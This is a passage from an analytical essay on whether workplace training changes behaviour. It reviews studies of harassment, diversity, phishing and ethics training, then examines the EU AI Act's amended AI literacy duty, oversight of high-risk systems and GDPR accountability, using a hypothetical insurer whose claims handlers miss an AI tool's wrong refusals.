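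Gains at one step may not carry over to the next. A handler may know about the burst-pipe error and care about it, but still have no time to check for it. Inferring better behaviour from test scores or questionnaires is therefore risky, though many evaluations of training measure only those.

It is hard to measure whether training reduces serious misconduct, partly because such misconduct is rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 employees commits detectable misconduct each year, and a very good course cuts the rate by a quarter. A company with 400 employees would then expect three cases a year rather than four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To detect that reduction by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), an experiment would need about 22,000 people in each group, and few employers are that large.

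A company may also have a legal reason not to test whether its training works. If it documents that the training failed, a prosecutor or an opponent in a lawsuit may later use that document against it. Even managers who sincerely hope the training works can prefer not to test it for this reason.

### Harassment training and the share of women managers

Training in sexual harassment law spread quickly among US employers even though there was little early evidence that it worked. In 1980, when such training hardly existed in the federal government, 42% of women working there reported experiencing at least one of six forms of harassment in the past two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, but the figure was still 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%. Training can raise reported rates by teaching people to recognise harassment, but the survey questions were about specific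 acts, which should limit this effect.

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019), which cites these surveys, examines whether more women become managers after employers introduce training. This outcome doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report harassment. Women who are harassed often leave their jobs, so if training reduces harassment, more women should stay and become managers. Dobbin and Kalev asked 805 private employers when they had introduced various programmes and combined the answers with the employers' annual reports to the government on the sex and race of their staff. The data cover 1971 to 2002, before online training became widespread.

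The researchers compared each workplace before and after it introduced a programme, which removes the influence of anything that stayed constant, such as its industry. They also controlled for other personnel policies, the local labour market and trends by state and industry.

Training for managers had different results from training for ordinary employees. After employers introduced manager training, the shares of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose. The estimated increase was 16% for white women in workplaces with the fewest women managers, and between 14% and 16% for black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in workplaces with the most. These increases are relative, so if white women held 5 of every 100 management jobs, a 16% increase would bring them to 5.8.

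Training for all employees produced no such gains. White women's share of management fell after employers introduced it, mainly in workplaces that already had many women managers. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to how the courses treat participants. Managers typically learn to watch for trouble and intervene, while employees usually get a list of forbidden acts and penalties, which treats men as potential offenders. In laboratory studies they cite, such courses improved knowledge of the rules, but men who already scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored higher afterwards.

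This explanation is plausible, but the study did not observe harassment or what happened in any course. Women become managers for many reasons, and a company that starts training its managers may also be trying to promote women in other ways. Dobbin and Kalev argued that if manager training simply signalled support for equality, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, and it did not. That makes this alternative less likely, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive introduced the training and also promoted more women. The employers also had to recall in 2002 when each programme had begun, sometimes decades earlier.

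### Attitudes that changed without behaviour

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of companies choosing when to train. For *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (2019), Chang, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a large global organisation to a short online course on bias or a comparison course on another subject. They measured attitudes and also recorded real decisions at work for up to 20 weeks, including which colleagues people chose to mentor or nominate for recognition.

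The course improved attitudes but did not change behaviour among groups that had been relatively less supportive of women. It changed some behaviour among groups that were already strongly supportive. Chang and colleagues found very little effect on men's behaviour, although men were among the people whose conduct such courses are mostly meant to influence.

Anyone who evaluated the course only by questionnaire would have judged it a success with the very employees whose behaviour did not change. But the experiment tested only one short course, and the employees had volunteered for it. People who would attend only if required might respond worse, or they might have more to learn. Choosing whom to mentor is also only a small part of how employees treat women at work.

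### Phishing tests

Computer security is one of the few subjects in which an employer can test behaviour directly, cheaply and often. In a *phishing* attack, a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. A security team can send harmless imitations and count how many people click. If 10% normally click, an experiment can detect a drop to 8.3% by sending a single email to about 4,500 people in each group. A study of rare misconduct needs far more people.

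Ho, Mirian and colleagues used this method for *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system that already required annual security training. Employees who had completed the training recently were no less likely to click than those who had completed it long before. This part of the study was not randomised. It also can't show whether the annual course is better than no course, since any benefit might last the whole year.

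In the randomised part, employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a training page, unless they were in the control group, which received no training. Some pages gave general advice, while others explained the clues in the email that had just fooled the employee. Some also asked questions. On average, the failure rate in the groups that received training was only 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group.

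The wording of the email mattered much more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message asking them to update their Outlook password, compared with about 31% for one announcing a change to the hospital system's vacation policy. A hospital that switched from the vacation email to the password email could report a much lower click rate even if its staff had learned nothing.

Ho and colleagues also found that three-quarters of people spent a minute or less on the training, and a third closed the page at once. Employees who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people who choose to finish a lesson are probably more careful to begin with.

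Two other large studies had similar results. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Training had no detectable effect on how often people clicked or reported a suspicious email, while the click rate rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training pages shown after a click could make people more likely to fall for later emails. But when employees had an easy way to report suspicious messages, enough of them did so quickly for the company to detect new attacks.

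The phishing results are the most direct measurements of trained behaviour in this literature, but they may not apply to every kind of training. A phishing email exploits a moment of inattention, so even someone who knows the rules perfectly can click. An employee considering a bribe has more time to remember what the course taught. The results may be more relevant to whether claims handlers will let a wrong refusal through, since that can also happen through inattention.

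### Better results from an exam and a bank

The strongest evidence that ethics teaching can change conduct comes from a licensing exam that many people must pass before they can advise US investors. The exam covers technical material as well as rules and ethics, and in 2010 the weight of rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compares advisers who passed the older version with those who passed the newer one.

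Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers with the same employer, in the same place and year, so that differences between firms or local markets would not distort the result. Advisers who had passed the exam with more ethics content were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers that were going through scandals. The researchers take this as a sign that the exam affected advisers' views of acceptable conduct, as well as their knowledge of particular rules.

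Advisers were not randomly assigned to exams. Those who passed before 2010 entered the profession at a different time from those who passed later, and the two groups may differ in ways the comparison can't account for. Kowaleski and colleagues checked whether the exam change had attracted a different kind of candidate and concluded that this did not explain the result. They could also count only officially recorded misconduct. If the older exam had taught advisers to hide misconduct better, the data would show the same improvement, though this explanation seems less plausible.

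For *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (2014), Warren, Gaspar and Laufer surveyed employees of a US bank before and after it introduced a more ordinary course of formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour than before, expressed stronger intentions to behave ethically and had more confidence in how the bank handled ethical problems. They also attached more importance to the bank's stated values at first, but that gain faded within the two years.

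The improvement lasted surprisingly long for a single session. But the study compared one bank before and after the training, so new managers or new rules could have had the same effect. The surveys relied on employees' reports of misconduct they had seen, and after ethics training some may have felt obliged to give a favourable picture. Others may have learned to recognise misconduct and so reported more of it, which would make the true improvement larger than the surveys suggest.

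Reviews that pool many evaluations also find gains. Waples, Antes and colleagues combined studies of 25 business ethics programmes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009) and found an average improvement of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who took a course would score higher than about 61% of those who did not. Watts, Medeiros and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences for *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017) and found a larger average effect, roughly half a standard deviation.

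Many of these evaluations tested students on knowledge, moral reasoning or responses to invented cases. They are good evidence that people can learn ethics from a course, at least long enough to do better on a test. They are much weaker evidence of whether an employee will refuse to falsify a record when her manager asks her to.

### What the more successful training has in common

The table compares the main studies. "Furthest step" means the last of the five steps, from attendance to outcome, that the researchers measured.

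| Study | Comparison | Furthest step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbin and Kalev, manager training | Same workplaces before and after | Outcome, by proxy | More women in management |
| Dobbin and Kalev, employee training | Same workplaces before and after | Outcome, by proxy | No gain, and fewer white women in management |
| Chang and colleagues | Randomised | Behaviour | Attitudes improved in some groups, behaviour in others |
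| Ho and colleagues, training after a click | Randomised | Behaviour | 1.7 points fewer failures |
| Kowaleski and colleagues | Advisers who passed different exams | Behaviour, from official records | About a quarter less misconduct |
| Warren and colleagues | One bank before and after | Behaviour, as employees reported it | Lasting improvement |
| Waples and colleagues | 25 programmes pooled | Mostly knowledge and attitude | 0.29 standard deviations |

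The randomised experiments that observed behaviour found small or patchy effects, while the larger gains come from studies that were not randomised or that relied on tests and surveys. This should lower confidence in the positive results somewhat, but it doesn't refute them, because the randomised experiments all tested brief online material that people could click through or ignore. None of the studies randomised people to anything as demanding as a licensing exam.

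That exam differs from a typical company course in several ways. Candidates study for it, and those who fail cannot get the licence. Many take it early in their careers, before an employer has taught them its habits. The questions cover decisions advisers will have to make. Because the exam combines these features, the study can't show which of them reduced misconduct.

Job-specific content and good timing don't seem to be enough by themselves. The phishing pages appeared seconds after an employee's mistake and explained the exact email they had clicked on, but achieved little. The case for early training rests mostly on the exam, and the improvement at the bank suggests that experienced employees can benefit too. The case for testing is somewhat stronger. A candidate has to pay attention to pass an exam, whereas a third of the hospital employees closed the page immediately. But a test helps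 only if people have to learn something to pass it, and a short quiz at the end of a 30-minute course probably doesn't require that.

Whether trainees have the power to act also seems to matter. A manager who learns to recognise harassment can intervene or move the harasser, while a junior employee can often do little more than complain. The harassment study supports this only indirectly, because manager courses also differed in content. Even so, the insurer would probably gain more from teaching team leaders to review refused claims and letting them lower the daily target than from repeating the general course for all 400 handlers.

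Most companies could test such a choice at little extra cost, because they rarely train everyone on the same day. If they draw lots to decide which teams go first, the teams still waiting are a fair comparison group. The insurer would then need to rework a sample of claims from both groups, which would take the weeks of skilled labour it has so far avoided.

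## The European AI literacy duty

European law does not require the insurer to run that comparison or otherwise find out what its handlers learned. It came closer to doing so before July 2026. Article 4 of the EU AI Act has imposed an AI literacy duty since February 2025, and legislators rewrote it less than 18 months later.

The duty is unusually broad. Many of the Act's requirements depend on how risky an AI system is, but Article 4 sits among the general provisions, outside the risk categories (Cabral, 2025). It therefore applies both to a hospital that reads scans with AI and to an office where people occasionally use a chatbot. The European Commission confirmed that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to translate text or write advertisements has to comply. Those employees should know, for example, that ChatGPT can produce false information.

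### The old and new wording

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 4. The table compares the old and new versions, using the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Same |
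| What they must do | "take measures to ensure" | "take measures to support" |
| How hard they must try | "to their best extent" | Not stated |
| What the measures are for | "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "the development of AI literacy" |
| Whose literacy | Staff, and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | Same |
| What they must consider | People's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people the system affects | Same |
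| Results for individuals | Not mentioned | No need to "guarantee any specific level" |
| Help from public bodies | Not mentioned | The Commission and member states must support organisations, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

Organisations still have a binding duty. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an "obligation of means", which is a duty to make a proper effort rather than achieve a result. A doctor, for instance, normally owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure.

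The old duty was already partly about effort, because an organisation that did its best and still fell short of a "sufficient level" would have complied. It would therefore slightly overstate the change to say that a duty of result has become a duty of effort. But the old duty required best efforts towards that level. The new wording omits both the target and the word "best", so it is unclear how much an organisation has to do to comply.

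The requirement to consider the context of use and the people the system affects is unchanged, and it now matters more. A regulator who objected to the insurer's generic course would probably rely on it.

### Why legislators lowered the requirement

The Commission originally proposed going further. In November 2025 it sought to drop the binding duty and have public authorities encourage AI literacy instead. In slides for national officials, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it argued that the old duty was "vaguely formulated", yet organisations could be fined for breaching it. The Commission's website described the proposal as replacing "unspecified obligations on operators" with support, and noted that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations.

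The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, recommending that organisations keep their own duty and that any new duty on governments be added to it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). In *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026), a European Policy Centre opinion piece, the policy analyst Samuel Goodger warned that even well-intentioned uses of AI can go wrong if people lack the know-how to scrutinise them. One of his examples is a welfare system that Amsterdam designed to reduce its caseworkers' bias and then withdrew after audits during a pilot found unforeseen problems. That example supports auditing at least as strongly as it supports training.

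Both objections were to the voluntary version, and the final law partly addresses them. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, after reaching a deal with the member states. The adopted text, European Parliament (2026), places a weaker duty on organisations and a new duty on governments to help them.

According to Recital 8 of the regulation, the reasons for the change are that stringent obligations do not suit every kind of provider and deployer, that they create extra work, particularly for smaller companies, and that AI literacy should be a priority for organisations whether or not they face sanctions.

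The concern about small firms is reasonable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot has no compliance department. But the old wording already let organisations take their circumstances into account, and legislators could have relaxed the duty for small firms alone. They also relaxed it for companies like the insurer, whose 400 claims handlers put it well above the EU's 250-employee limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. The last reason could also support a stricter duty, because companies that already treated AI literacy as a priority would have had little extra to do.

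The Commission's complaint about vagueness is stronger, because it is unfair to fine a company for missing a level that nobody has defined. Legislators could have defined the level, at least for staff whose decisions affect other people's money or health. They removed it instead, so a company no longer has to guess what "sufficient" means, but it still has to guess which measures are adequate. Interface similarly argued in its August 2026 brief (PDF) that the change reduces organisations' legal exposure but leaves AI literacy poorly defined in practice.

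### How a company can comply while its staff learn nothing

Suppose the insurer replaces its generic course with a much better one. Handlers spend two hours on the tool they use, practise on burst-pipe claims, and learn when to pass a case to a team leader. Afterwards the insurer tests them on 50 old claims and finds that they still let six in ten wrong refusals stand.

The handlers' literacy was arguably not sufficient. Under the old wording, an insurer that knew this and did nothing more would have struggled to argue that it had done its best. Under the new wording, the insurer has probably complied in full, because it took measures that suited its staff and their work. The law therefore permits this means–ends decoupling.

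The old wording would rarely have exposed the problem either. The European Commission advised that Article 4 did not oblige organisations to measure what their employees knew, so few would have had test results to show it.

The softer duty may help where companies avoid testing their training for legal reasons. Poor test scores alone no longer suggest a breach of Article 4, so the insurer should be a little less afraid of collecting them, though the article gives it no reason to start. Some legal risk remains, because the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that supervises much of the Act in Germany, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it causes harm. A policyholder's lawyer could use a test showing that handlers miss most wrong refusals as evidence of such a failure.

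### Who can punish a breach

National authorities' powers to enforce the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. Many countries were late to prepare. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 in March 2026. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) took on its role on 29 July 2026, four days before the powers took effect.

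The Dutch government did not publish a draft of its own law for consultation until 20 April 2026, according to Conventus Law. The draft would make the AFM, the country's financial markets regulator, responsible for AI literacy at financial firms whose operations it already supervises. It also contains rules on sanctions, according to the AFM's assessment of how the draft would work in practice, *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie*.

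National sanctions matter because the Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 4. Its penalty provision, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces, lists the breaches that carry specific maximum fines, and Article 4 is not among them. For breaking the rules on high-risk systems, by contrast, an authority can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission told organisations that penalties for poor AI literacy would depend on national law, had to be proportionate, and would be more likely if someone could prove that inadequate training had led to an incident.

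No authority appears to have announced a penalty under Article 4 by early December 2026. This is still weak evidence about enforcement, because the authorities have had their powers for only four months and investigations take longer. Member states must report the fines they impose under the Act to the Commission every year, which should eventually make it easier to see whether anyone enforces the literacy duty.

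An insurer could still be fined under the Act's own list if it gave an authority incorrect or misleading training records in reply to a request. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A large company that trained nobody may therefore risk less under the Act than one that also sent the regulator an invented attendance list. Genuine records could help a company that has broken another part of the Act, because authorities must consider its "technical and organisational measures" when they set a fine. This resembles the American discount for compliance programmes, but has no fixed formula.

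A regulator also has to find out that something is wrong. The Bundesnetzagentur tells organisations that supervisors do not regularly check compliance with Article 4 in advance. Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the authority. But a policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim sees only a letter and can't tell whether the handler knew how the tool fails. The handlers and their team leaders know, but they would be reporting their own employer.

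In terms of the earlier cost model, inspections are likely to be rare, and the penalty depends on the country. Inspectors are also less likely than before to find a breach, because a handler's failure to learn anything is no longer evidence of one. A lawsuit after a serious mistake is probably a larger threat to the insurer. It would rest on national law, since the European Commission notes that the Act creates no right to compensation.

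### What counts as evidence

Before Article 4 was amended, the Commission advised that organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur gives similar guidance on the new wording. It recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part, so that an organisation can prove "at any time" that it complies. This is a fair reading of the new Article 4, because if the duty is to take measures, a record of them is good evidence that an organisation has done so.

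Both authorities advise organisations to do more than keep a list. The Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and told organisations to work out which systems they use, what could go wrong and what their staff already know. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends regular evaluation, for example of whether the measures met their objectives. An insurer that evaluated its measures seriously would discover its burst-pipe problem. But Article 4 does not mention evaluation, and the insurer's file would look much the same without it.

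### What organisations have done so far

The European Commission publishes a collection of more than 40 AI literacy programmes from companies and public bodies. It gathered the first ones from members of the AI Pact, a scheme of voluntary pledges, and opened a second survey to everyone in April 2025. Organisations described their own programmes, and the Commission checked only that the descriptions were transparent and reliable enough to publish. It does not endorse or evaluate the programmes, and it says that copying one does not automatically create a presumption of compliance.

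The collection is useful for ideas, but it can't show what a typical employer does, because organisations that are proud of their training are more likely to submit it. It could also lead to legal endogeneity. The amended Article 4 obliges the Commission to publish practical examples of "how to comply". If the Commission takes these from programmes that companies have already submitted, the companies' own reading of the duty becomes the official one, even if the examples carry disclaimers. A national authority would find it hard to punish an insurer whose course closely resembles a Commission example. The Commission could reduce this risk by choosing examples in which the organisation measured what changed.

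Data on how many employers train their staff are patchy. A presentation by the Bundesnetzagentur reports that four in ten companies that use AI offer measures to build AI literacy. If that is right, most of these companies offer none, although the duty covers them all. A 2025 World Economic Forum employer survey, which Interface cites, found that 77% of firms planned to train staff to work alongside AI. This does not contradict the first figure, because it counts plans and includes training meant to raise productivity.

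AI use is spreading quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large companies the share was 55%. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, surveyed more than 20,000 office workers who use AI, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year before. That may well be true, but people are also less able to spot errors in kinds of work that are new to them.

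These official figures on companies probably miss some use, because employees can open a chatbot in a browser without telling anyone. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations begin by identifying which systems people use and for what purpose. If a claims handler at an insurer pastes a claim file into a personal chatbot account, that use will not appear in the inventory, and a course on the insurer's official tool won't prepare her for the chatbot's mistakes. The insurer's training records could still be complete for every system it knows about.

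### Does AI training work?

The think tank Interface published its brief on 25 August 2026 in two versions that differ on the evidence for AI literacy programmes. In the PDF, Interface states twice that "no published evidence" shows that any such programme does what Article 4 requires. Interface omits this claim from the web version and makes the milder point that validated assessments would let organisations find out whether their measures work.

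The amendment may explain why the PDF and web versions differ. The PDF describes the duty as ensuring a "sufficient level" of literacy and treats the change as provisional, whereas the web version describes the current law. It made sense to ask whether a programme had achieved what Article 4 required under the old wording, but a suitable course now meets the requirement simply by taking place, so the original sentence would no longer describe the law accurately. The amendment doesn't change the underlying question of whether people who take these courses get better at catching an AI system's mistakes.

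The PDF offers three possible reasons for the lack of evidence:

- **Motive.** Employers mostly train people to get more out of AI tools, while the law is concerned with how the tools fail. Someone can write excellent prompts and still not notice a wrong answer.
- **Quality.** No authority accredits courses, so vendors can sell training that looks compliant without testing whether anyone learned from it.
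- **Measurement.** A 2024 review by Lintner found that the existing tests of AI literacy were made for students and the general public. Researchers had checked few of them beyond basic validity, and none across cultures.

The third reason is weaker than it seems. Lintner reviewed tests of AI literacy, not training programmes, and an employer can find out whether a course worked without a general test. The insurer could count how many wrong refusals its handlers catch before and after the course. It is also hard to show that no evidence exists anywhere, since many companies never publish their evaluations.

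Still, the results for radiologists and phishing pages give good reason to doubt that short courses help much. A busy person who knows that the tool makes mistakes can still accept one.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes a broader argument against compulsory training. It argues that organisations are still mostly experimenting with AI, so there are few settled routines to teach, and that a mandate encourages people to learn technical details of little use at work. The foundation puts technical and organisational measures first because training protects only if people then act correctly in everyday decisions. At the insurer, one such measure might be software that sends every water-damage refusal to a second handler.

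That safeguard would probably prevent more wrong refusals than any course. But somebody has to notice the burst-pipe problem before anyone can build a safeguard against it, and handlers who understand how the tool can fail are the most likely to notice. The foundation's point about missing routines also applies to some jobs more than others. An office trying out a chatbot has few routines, but claims handlers make the same kind of decision with the same tool all day.

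### Interface's three tiers and the case for measuring first

Interface proposes that organisations sort people into tiers by how they interact with AI, not by seniority or technical background. Each tier includes the requirements of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should understand | Evidence the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, general risks | A record of awareness training or similar |
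| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI | How their own system fails, how to check its output, when to escalate | Training records for that system, and a written explanation of how the training fits the role and its risks |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise malfunction and bias, and when to intervene or override | A documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

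The framework is a clear improvement on giving everyone the same course. The written explanation at L1 is particularly useful, because the insurer would struggle to explain why a general introduction to AI prepares handlers to question a refusal. But only the top tier requires a competence assessment. The insurer's handlers belong at L1, so the insurer could meet the requirements with a well-designed course and a sensible memo, even if the handlers kept approving the same mistakes. In the web version, Interface acknowledges that completion records show only that a measure took place, and also suggests proportionate assessments.

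Both versions of the brief advise against certificates for now. In the PDF, Interface argues that a certificate is only as good as the test behind it, and that nobody has yet validated a suitable test. A certificate introduced today would mostly record attendance and make untested courses look rigorous. Employers would buy the cheapest course that led to it, and vendors would gain nothing by spending money on better teaching. Interface wants governments to commission a validated way of measuring understanding first.

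The United Kingdom has taken a different approach. Its government aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, up from an earlier target of 7.5 million, and people who complete courses on its AI Skills Hub earn a government-backed digital badge. The hub checks courses against a national benchmark for content, so a badge is some evidence of what a course covered, but it doesn't show that the holder can spot a wrong answer from an AI system.

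The drawback of Interface's advice is that validating a test could take years, and meanwhile buyers of training have little information to judge it by. The licensing exam for American investment advisers also weakens the case against early certification, though that exam was demanding and failing it had consequences. A certificate in AI literacy might be worth having even before researchers had perfected the test, provided that handlers could fail the test. It would not be worth having if everybody received it after 30 minutes.

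A validated general test may also be less useful than Interface hopes. A handler could score well on questions about bias and invented facts without knowing that her tool misreads the exclusion for gradual water damage. The test would be useful to the insurer only if handlers with higher scores caught more wrong refusals, and the insurer can only check this with its own claims.

### Competent overseers for high-risk systems

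The Act has a stricter rule on staff, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or lenders use to assess credit. Article 26(2) requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Even before legislators weakened Article 4, Cabral expected it to require less knowledge of ordinary staff than Article 26(2) requires of these overseers.

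This duty requires the overseer to be competent, so a deployer cannot meet it merely by holding a course. An inspector could give a bank's credit officer ten applications that the AI system had scored wrongly and see how many she caught. If she missed them all, the bank could hardly argue that it had chosen a competent overseer, however many courses she had attended. The same result would do little to show that the bank had breached Article 4.

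Authority and support matter just as much. A credit officer who recognises a wrong score but needs three signatures to change it lacks authority, and one with five minutes per application arguably lacks support. Training cannot solve either problem. Companies can still comply only on paper, for instance by naming an overseer and never giving her time to do the job. But they risk more, because the Act lists breaches of Article 26 among those that can be fined.

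This rule probably would not cover the insurer's claims tool. The Act's list of high-risk insurance uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. Only Article 4 therefore applies to handlers who refuse to pay for a flooded kitchen.

The rule does not apply yet, even to systems on the list. The European Union postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission explained in its slides for national officials that no system legally counts as high-risk until the high-risk provisions apply (Council of the EU).

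One of the Commission's arguments for relaxing Article 4, meant to reassure critics, was that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations. The same regulation weakens that argument because it delayed those obligations by 16 months for many of the most consequential uses. Until December 2027, a bank has the same duty under the AI Act to prepare its credit officers as an advertising agency has to prepare its copywriters.

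Some deployers may have longer to comply. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that this also covers further units of the same model. A private lender that buys an established credit-scoring tool in 2028 might therefore not have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26(2) until the vendor significantly redesigns the tool. Public authorities have a separate deadline.

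## What GDPR accountability changed and what it only documented

The AI literacy duty is too recent to show how companies behave after years under such a law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires organisations to keep records, assess risks and appoint qualified staff. It has applied since May 2018, so researchers have had time to test from outside whether companies treat people's data differently.

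### What organisations have to demonstrate

The GDPR sets principles for using personal data. An organisation needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract. It must use the data for the purposes it stated, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and delete what it no longer needs. Under the principle of *accountability* in Article 5(2), the organisation is responsible for complying with the other principles and must be able to show that it does.

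Suppose a regulator suspects that the insurer keeps photographs of customers' homes for too long. The regulator can ask the insurer to show when and how it deletes them, without first finding an old photograph. The directive that the GDPR replaced generally required organisations to notify the regulator of their data processing. The GDPR dropped that general duty, so most of the documentation now stays inside the organisation unless a regulator asks for it.

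| Duty | Document | Who reads it | What it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of processing | An inventory of the data the organisation uses, why, who receives it and, where possible, when it will be deleted | Compliance staff, and the regulator on request | The organisation knows what it holds and deletes what it doesn't need |
| Impact assessment, for high-risk processing | A description of the project, its risks and the safeguards | Project managers and the data protection officer, and the regulator if a high risk remains | Managers redesign or drop risky projects before they start |
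| Data protection officer, for public authorities and some companies | A registered appointment, written advice, reports to management | Top management | Somebody independent checks the work and has a say before decisions |

The insurer might write in its record that it deletes claim files ten years after a claim closes. If files past that limit are still on a shared drive, the record accurately describes the policy but not what the insurer does.

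The insurer's impact assessment could go wrong in a less obvious way. It would probably need one for its AI tool, because the tool evaluates people's claims and can cost them money. Whoever writes the assessment has to consider wrong refusals and list the safeguards against them. The obvious safeguard is the policy that a handler checks every recommendation. The compliance department could cite that policy as evidence that the remaining risk is low, without looking at any claims to see whether the checks work. The insurer then wouldn't have to consult the regulator, even though handlers still let six in ten wrong refusals stand.

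The insurer also has an interest in the answer because it wants to use the tool. Quelle (2018) argued in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* that tailoring compliance to risk could move organisations beyond "tick-box" compliance, but that it relies on them to work out what better compliance means. This leaves plenty of room for legal endogeneity.

A data protection officer might catch the problem. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the law and deals with the regulator. The organisation must involve the officer early, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. Unlike a form, an officer can ask unanticipated questions, such as how often handlers disagree with the tool, though the GDPR can't guarantee that the officer has time to ask them.

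### What privacy professionals report

noyb is an Austrian organisation that files legal complaints about privacy violations. For noyb's *DPO survey* (2024), more than 1,000 data protection professionals answered questions about compliance. 74% said that a regulator who walked into an average company would find "relevant violations". Yet most also believed that the GDPR had "significantly improved" how companies handle personal data, and 59% thought that most companies would mostly comply with its core rules.

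These answers are compatible, because a company can follow most of the rules and still break an important one. The 74% reflects respondents' opinions of an average company, which most of them have never inspected, rather than a measured violation rate. People who answer a campaigning organisation's survey may also be more critical than their colleagues. Their answers about their own jobs are probably more reliable. Forty-six percent said that sales and marketing staff had actively pressed them to limit compliance, and 32% reported such pressure from senior managers.

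A second survey, noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, asked which parts of the law take the most work and which protect people. noyb received 1,190 responses in July 2025 and analysed 510, excluding people who skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies were not subject to the GDPR. It advertised the survey through its own newsletter and social media accounts, and most respondents worked in organisations with at least 500 employees. On average they reported more hours than a working week contains, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing workloads.

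| Part of the GDPR | Workload | Protection for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Considerable | Extremely useful |
| Telling people how their data is used | High | Very useful |
| People's right to see their data | Fairly low | Very useful |
| Reporting data breaches | Fairly low | Reasonably useful |
| Records of processing | High | Divided, leaning towards useful |
| Impact assessments | Substantial | Limited |

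Impact assessments received this poor rating even though they are meant by law for the riskiest projects. Among professionals working for organisations that decide how to use data, 82% said that risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. noyb concludes that the assessments serve to legitimise what the organisation already wants to do. That may be unfair in some cases, because a project team that expects an assessment may drop its worst ideas before anyone starts writing it. The assessment would then nearly always approve what remains, and an officer who saw only the final document would call the outcome predefined.

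Contracts with outside suppliers, which the table leaves out, may take even more time. The GDPR requires an organisation to sign a contract with every *processor*, a company such as a cloud provider that handles data on its behalf. The contract is supposed to put the customer in control, but 85% of respondents said that processors often have the dominant market power, and 80.4% regarded the contracts as hardly enforceable "paper compliance". A small firm can't renegotiate its terms with Amazon or Microsoft. However, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 13 cloud providers, all of which had updated their agreements in line with the GDPR.

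For *Data protection in practice* (2023), the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, invited data protection officers at about 4,600 organisations to answer an online survey about their organisations in March 2022. It received 805 replies, a response rate of 23% after excluding people outside the target group, and it warns that the results are not representative. Only 38% said their organisation worked continually and systematically on data protection to a large extent. Just over half (52%) said their organisation largely followed its own guidelines, while 13% said it followed them very little or not at all.

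Full-time officers were more likely than part-time officers to describe the work as systematic (46% against 37%), but less likely to say that the organisation largely followed its guidelines (45% against 55%). Organisations with a full-time officer may be larger and harder to control. Or full-time officers may have more time to notice when people ignore the guidelines, in which case the part-timers' answers are too optimistic.

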